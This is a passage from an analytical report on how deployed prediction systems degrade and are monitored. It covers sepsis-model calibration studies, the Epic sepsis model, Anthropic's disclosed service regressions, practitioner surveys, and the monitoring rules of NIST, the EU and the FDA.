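| Patients | Patients who develop sepsis | Score at release | Score after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 30% |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 10% |

The scores still rank the patients in the same order, so the AUC is 0.69 both times, but the calibration slope falls from 1 to about 0.8. If the hospital sends an alert for scores above 20%, alerts double from 100 to 200 per 1,000 patients. The system catches 45 septic patients instead of 30, but false alerts rise from 70 to 155. Total failures (missed cases plus false alerts) rise from 125 to 195.

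A hospital that instead sent a nurse to the 100 highest-scoring patients would see no difference, because it would still pick the same 100. So the harm from lost calibration depends on how the hospital uses the score. Kopanitsa doesn't report how alerts or missed cases changed at the systems' own cutoffs, and without those figures nobody can convert the falling slopes into failure rates per patient.

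### A gap at release and a slowing decline

Kopanitsa also repeated the comparison with other definitions of early use. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its validation value in the first three months, 0.11 below in the first six and 0.14 below in the first nine. These figures allow a rough separation of the release-day mismatch from later degradation. If the loss starts at g and grows by r a month, its average over the first T months is

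$$g+\frac{rT}{2}$$

All three figures fit a slope that was 0.05 too low on release day (g = 0.05) and then fell by 0.02 a month (r = 0.02). The AUC had no gap at release and fell by about 0.007 a month.

Extending these lines would have overestimated the later losses. The later phase ran from month 6 to somewhere between months 18 and 24, so its midpoint was between months 12 and 15. The lines predict an average slope loss of 0.29 to 0.35 by then, and an AUC loss of 0.08 to 0.10. The actual losses were 0.23 and 0.045. The published figures are rounded and cover only four systems, but they suggest the decline slowed.

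### Missing inputs and late data

Kopanitsa looked for explanations by relating the calibration slope in each interval to changes in the data feed and the patients. The table gives standardised coefficients. For example, when System A's share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher, its slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower.

| Change in service | System A | System B | System C | System D |
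|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Longer data delays | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Different inputs available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Different outcome rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Different patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

None of the demographic coefficients was distinguishable from zero. In Systems A and B, the inputs that were increasingly missing were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory values, and unfinished notes. A monitor that checked only for new kinds of patient might have missed this increase in missing inputs.

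Engineers can count missing inputs as soon as the system makes a prediction, but labels arrive later. Labels typically took 1 to 3 days for System A, 3 to 14 days for B, and 2 to 8 weeks for C. Kopanitsa gives 7 to 30 days for D, although a patient can't be labeled free of a 30-day outcome until 30 days have passed. Kopanitsa therefore recommends using missing and late data as an early warning, then confirming any problem with labels.

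The evidence for that early warning is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Two quantities that both drift steadily for two years will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa included time in the pooled analysis and calls the results associations, not causes. The paper reports that changes in the data feed came before or alongside the loss of calibration, but it gives no coefficients for the delayed effect. Kopanitsa also did not test an alarm rule, so it is unknown how many false alarms one would raise.

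Four systems from one organisation can't show what share of hospital systems degrade. The results are hard to check because the systems are anonymous, the data are restricted and the paper has a single author. To study fixed systems, Kopanitsa had to leave out those whose operators often retrained them or changed their cutoffs, and these better-maintained systems may degrade less.

### The Epic sepsis model at many hospitals

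Other studies cover more hospitals but don't track changes with age. The best-known ones concern the sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

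The definition of sepsis may explain much of this difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise, though he says its analysis wasn't wrong. Epic replied, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert cutoff would reduce false positives. It would, but the AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so this doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63.

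Results also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, and chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

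Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version during live use at four US health systems. The study set the cutoff at each site so that the model caught 60% of septic patients. The last column adds up the missed cases and false alerts implied by the results.

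| Health system | Months of data | AUC | Cutoff score | Failures per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4 | 0.82 | 14 | 18 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 17 | 0.85 | 29 | 14 |
| Emory Healthcare | 2 | 0.90 | 37 | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 13 | 0.92 | 35 | 5 |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which predicted the AUC at these sites well this time and were if anything slightly pessimistic. They were much less useful for predicting the failure rate, which differed almost fourfold between sites even with separately chosen cutoffs. The AUC also differed by 0.10 between sites, more than any of Kopanitsa's systems lost over time. A hospital that buys such a model may therefore learn more from a local test than from an estimate of how fast the model degrades.

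These failure rates leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model can't score patients reliably that early without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of septic patients. If the requirement is an alert for every septic patient, those patients count as misses, and the share the model caught there falls from 60% to 42%.

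The study gives one AUC for each site's whole period, so it can't show whether performance was stable. Oregon's 17 months would be long enough to look for a trend if the researchers split them up. The old version ran silently alongside the new one, which allows an indirect comparison with earlier results. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, so at Michigan it was at least 0.65 in 2024 and 2025. The 0.63 in the earlier Michigan study came from patients treated in 2018 and 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). These figures show no sign of degradation over five years, although an update to the model or a difference in how the studies labelled sepsis could hide it.

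### When a warning changes the outcome

In the replay example, successful treatment made a score's detection rate look like 67% when it was 80%. Records from any live system can be distorted in this way. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect with a published hospital model. They relabelled some flagged patients as treated, and some of those as having avoided the bad outcome. The model's AUC fell even though its predictions had not changed. In another simulation, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, and the measured detection rate was about 40% too low in relative terms.

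They also propose a correction. If d patients have the outcome, m of them had no alert, and treatment prompted by alerts prevented c further cases, the true detection rate is

$$1-\frac{m}{d+c}$$

In the example, 60 patients developed sepsis, 20 of them without an alert, and treatment prevented 40 cases. The corrected rate is 1 − 20/(60 + 40), or 80%. To estimate c, the number of prevented cases, the hospital needs to know how many more patients it treats because of the alerts and how well the treatment works. If it treats 80 more patients and the treatment prevents sepsis in half of them, c is 40.

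Estimating the treatment's effect is the hard part, because doctors tend to treat sicker patients first. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

An alert can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to be counted as septic, and so makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers point out that sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because the old version was already sending alerts and could have had the same effect.

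*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more harmful case. A model might give a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival at a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. The patient goes without it and dies, and the prediction is counted as correct. A model retrained on such deaths will give the next patient an even lower chance.

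Stable accuracy therefore doesn't always show that a model is useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding on treatment. If doctors had used its predictions to change patients' outcomes, its original probabilities would no longer be right.

Successful treatment could also explain part of the decline that Kopanitsa found. Systems A and B, which prompted ward staff to act, lost the most calibration. But the outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% for System A and between 6.4% and 7.0% for System B. Widespread prevention should have lowered those rates, unless the patients were also becoming sicker.

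### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Providers often replace their language models, so users can't assume that a model stays fixed. In a 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Guan and colleagues cite the study as evidence of drift in mathematics, programming and answers to sensitive questions.

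Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that these results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran each reply exactly as written, so correct code failed. Every number in the mathematics test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, either habit would score about 50%.

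Whether the formatting change was a failure depends on what the user needed. Failures would have risen suddenly for a company whose software ran the replies automatically, but not for a person who copied the code by hand.

Changed answers are also weak evidence of decline. Guan and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of the questions in a radiology exam when researchers repeated it months later. Some answers would differ even if the exam were repeated the same day, because the model chooses its words partly at random, and a new answer can correct an earlier mistake.

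### Quality losses that providers' tests missed

Providers have more direct evidence because they know what they changed. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when its services got worse. Users complained during both, and Anthropic traced each decline to three overlapping changes.

| Change | Dates | Requests or users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
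| Faulty server settings that put stray characters in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault in choosing the next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
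| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models |

The routing error shows why it matters whether a failure rate counts requests or users. The error affected under 1% of requests at first, but Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a long run of worse answers while most noticed nothing.

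In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an error that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. They removed it the following August, believing that they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed the compiler fault, a different error that the workaround had been hiding. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests didn't detect these problems, partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Faults that affect few requests are hard to detect even with a good test. If a model fails 20% of test questions normally and 30% on the wrong servers, sending 0.8% of requests to those servers raises its overall failure rate to 20.08%. Detecting that rise would take about 1.5 million questions, under the assumptions used earlier to calculate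 test sizes for monitoring. At the peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, it would take about 3,900, provided that the test used the same servers as the public.

In 2026, Claude Code's problems were in the software around the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. Based on its tests, it expected only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users quickly complained. Willison (2026) describes a second problem, a bug in how the software deleted old reasoning after a user returned to an idle session. It was supposed to do this once but did it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

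According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic said it missed these faults because its staff used different versions of the program from the public, the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and its tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop caused by the instruction about short replies. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. In 2026, it again reported that neither its tests nor its own staff's use had at first reproduced what users described.

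OpenAI made a similar change when users reported that its coding tool Codex had got worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes moving all employees to the same setup as outside customers, adding a feedback command, and running extra tests on different combinations of hardware.

### Who noticed first

Users noticed the problems first in both of Anthropic's cases, but their reports were a slow signal. Complaints began in early August 2025, and the company didn't open an investigation until late that month because it couldn't at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback. In 2026 it began looking into reports in early March and removed the last fault on 20 April. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm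 all of her claims.

Complaints are most useful for detecting errors when users can judge an answer themselves. A programmer can see that code doesn't run, but a nurse who gets a score of 30% can't tell that it should be 15%. In the hospital studies, researchers found the problems only by comparing thousands of predictions with later outcomes. Slightly wrong medical advice from a language model might also go unnoticed for a long time, because the people asking often don't know the right answer.

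The published accounts allow a crude estimate of how often such faults occur. Anthropic disclosed six in the nine months from August 2025 to April 2026. If faults were independent and continued at that rate, the chance of at least one in any three months would be 86%. But the six came in two clusters, and counting each cluster as one event lowers the chance to 49%. Both figures may be too high because the nine-month period begins and ends with a fault, or too low because the count omits any faults that nobody noticed.

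## What operators say they can monitor and what regulators require

The hospitals and AI companies in those records had looked for problems and published what they found. Researchers and government agencies have held workshops and sent questionnaires to learn how other operators monitor their systems. They recorded what people said and didn't inspect the systems.

### What NIST heard and what it concluded

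In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) sorts the results into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies these categories to the sepsis alert.

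| Category | Question | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of septic patients who get an alert |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How long nurses wait for a score |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | How often nurses dismiss alerts |
| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with the scores |
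| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Use of the score for an unapproved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on health across many hospitals |

The failure rate belongs mainly to the first category. A hospital's system can do well in the second, delivering every score on time, while missing more septic patients each month.

Workshop participants asked how to detect when a model has become stale and whether anyone had established a baseline for its performance. They also said they lacked good ground truth (verified outcomes). NIST classed drift and missing ground truth as barriers, meaning known obstacles, and baselines and alarm thresholds as a gap, meaning an area that has had too little attention. Without a baseline, an operator who measures a 3% failure rate a year after release can't tell whether the system has degraded or always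 failed that often.

Participants also had trouble keeping logs for systems whose parts run in different places. The hospital's laboratory, its patient-record system and the score's supplier might each keep a separate log. To find out why a septic patient got no alert, an engineer would have to match the entries in all three logs by patient and time.

Other companies hold some of the missing information. One participant complained of being unable to see what outside suppliers' applications do with an organisation's data. According to one paper in the review, developers of general-purpose models don't know how people use them unless the companies deploying them pass this on. Another paper notes that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. NIST concluded that the ecosystem for sharing information is immature. This makes forecasting harder,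 because a forecast needs both the test results, which the developer has, and the operational profile, which the deployer sees.

NIST considers monitoring necessary but says that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still at an early stage. It also suggests that people who monitor functionality are more concerned with how to measure than with what to measure. Some participants seemed less sure about what to measure, and one said it was often unclear what exactly to monitor. AI 800-4 does not test a monitoring method or require anyone to use one.

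NIST's counts also can't show how common each problem is, because NIST counted remarks and papers in each category, not the organisations that had the problem. Two of the three workshops were invitation-only, with 33 and 26 people, and the third had 157. These numbers add up to 216, although NIST gives a total of over 250. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role. NIST asked for gaps and barriers, so operators whose monitoring worked well had less to contribute. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from staff notes.

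### How many teams monitor their systems

Surveys give percentages, though their samples are no more representative. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 machine learning practitioners in 11 countries. Of all respondents, 77% said they monitor their systems in production: 47% with automated methods, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a combination of these.

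About three-quarters of those who monitor had encountered problems in service, compared with about half of those who don't. Monitoring may reveal problems that other teams miss, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong. The group that doesn't monitor contains only about 20 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Sixty percent of respondents said they take two days or less to identify and fix a problem. This is plausible for a crash or a slow response, but not for a small rise in the failure rate, which can take weeks or months of verified outcomes to detect. The respondents were probably thinking of faults that are obvious without labels. Slow responses and infrastructure faults together made up 39% of the problems they described, and poor model performance made up 38%.

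Many respondents used Prometheus and Grafana, which collect measurements and display them as charts. They can plot a failure rate only if someone supplies the verified outcomes. Naveed and colleagues list predictions paired with true outcomes among the data that teams collect, but don't report how many teams collect these pairs.

They conclude that missing labels weren't a major concern, because problems with data quality and availability made up only 8% of the challenges described. But only about 31 people answered that question, so 8% could be two or three people. A team that monitors only response times also wouldn't notice missing labels, because it doesn't need them.

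An earlier survey suggests less monitoring. Zimelewicz, Alves and colleagues, in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, collected 188 complete responses between January and April 2022. They asked what share of the projects that reach production have their models monitored, and 160 people answered. A third said less than 20%, and about a fifth said 80% or more. Using the midpoint of each range, the average share is about 42%.

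The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.8% to 33.3% for the first of these figures, which is far too narrow for 160 answers. A sample of that size normally leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points in either direction. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples from the answers, and their interval seems to reflect the uncertainty in the average of those resamples rather than the uncertainty from having so few respondents.

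Respondents also reported which aspects of a model they monitor. About 63% chose inputs and outputs, 62% outputs and decisions, 28% explanations of the outputs, and 13% fairness. Zimelewicz and colleagues suggest that monitoring decisions allows a team to compare predictions with real outcomes, but respondents weren't asked whether they did this. So neither survey shows what share of teams measure a failure rate from verified outcomes. The 63% who monitor inputs and outputs could be using only methods that need no labels, which have the limits already described.

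More teams may have started monitoring recently. In DataTalks.Club's 2024–2025 community survey, *Machine Learning & MLOps*, 58% of respondents said they didn't monitor models in production. A year later, 30% said so. Part of this drop reflects who answered, because the share who deploy no models also fell, from 38% to 17%. If everyone who deploys no models said they don't monitor, the share of other respondents who don't monitor fell from about 32% to about 16%. But in the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *State of Production ML* (2025), 42% of respondents named monitoring as a challenge, more than named any other.

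These figures all depend on who chose to reply. Naveed and colleagues found most of their participants through social media and direct messages on LinkedIn, and paid another 28 through a recruitment website. Zimelewicz and colleagues recruited through industry contacts and social media, and about 40% of the respondents who gave a country were in Brazil. People interested in monitoring are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the 77% may be too high. The 2022 survey covered the whole development process, so it may have attracted a broader group.

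Respondents may also mean different things by monitoring. One team may review a sample of outputs every day while another has a dashboard that nobody has opened for months, and both can truthfully say they monitor. Researchers could learn more by asking each team what caused its last ten alarms and how it responded.

### The EU requires a plan and performance data

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up post-market monitoring based on a written plan. The Act defines high-risk systems mostly by what they are used for. Providers must collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

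Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have a monitoring plan and measure performance, but not to forecast it. It doesn't set a sample size, a schedule or a maximum failure rate. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so one provider might argue for checking 100 cases a year and another for 10,000. If the failure rate was known to be 2% at release, a random sample of 100 cases a year would be too small to reliably detect a doubling.

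According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so its monitoring duty will presumably take effect on the same dates.

Providers will often need data from the organisations that use their systems. A company that sells a sepsis score can't calculate the score's failure rate unless hospitals report which patients developed sepsis. The duty therefore depends on the kind of data sharing that NIST found to be immature. Technical standards may not settle the details, since Rao and colleagues cite an analysis that found existing international standards and the AI Act define "AI system" differently.

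### The FDA has mostly asked questions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their lives. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. This recommendation isn't binding. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency would issue a final version. An FDA agenda puts that version on its B-list, which is for documents the agency intends to publish if it has the resources.

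Later that year, the FDA asked for public comment in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025). It said that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks can provide a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. It asked which performance measures people use and over what period, what prompts a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to degradation.

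These questions were about measuring performance after release, and none covered how to forecast a failure rate or how accurate past forecasts had been. The request was for discussion only and did not require a measured rate or a plan. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026 the FDA followed with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as software that writes medical text. The paper discusses several possible approaches to monitoring, with more monitoring for riskier devices, and is open for comment until 19 October 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the discussion paper and notes that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper therefore doesn't require a forecast, a measured failure rate or a plan either.

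According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI medical devices before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. In a passage quoted by RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency says these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for representative testing to be practical.

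Relying on monitoring after release would mean learning about some failures from patients instead of test cases. Suppose a manufacturer has to show that software for writing discharge summaries fails on fewer than 1 summary in 1,000. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 verified summaries without a failure. If doctors check 20 a day after release, this takes 150 days, and the software's failure rate is uncertain while it is in use during that time.

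### Radiologists advise local tests and repeated checks

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand recommend testing a model's accuracy on the population it will serve before introducing it, then monitoring it for any drift in accuracy. The initial local test gives the hospital a baseline for later comparisons. The societies consider monitoring more important for systems that act autonomously or continue to learn during use. Their advice isn't legally binding.

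Brady and colleagues also say that transparency includes telling users how accurate a system should be and under what conditions it should work as intended. This is close to asking for a forecast, but a vendor could just repeat its pre-release test result, which would be a forecast only if the vendor also said how long it expected that accuracy to last.

They warn about automation bias, the tendency to prefer an AI system's decision to a human one, which may be stronger when a radiologist is tired. This bias can also distort re-evaluation of the software. Suppose the software misses 5% of tumours at first and 10% two years later, and radiologists who see its output go along with half of its misses. If the hospital uses their reports as labels, it will find only half of the missed tumours and measure miss rates of about 2.6% and 5.3%. To measure the real rates, it needs to have radiologists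 read some scans without seeing the software's output, or use later evidence such as biopsies.
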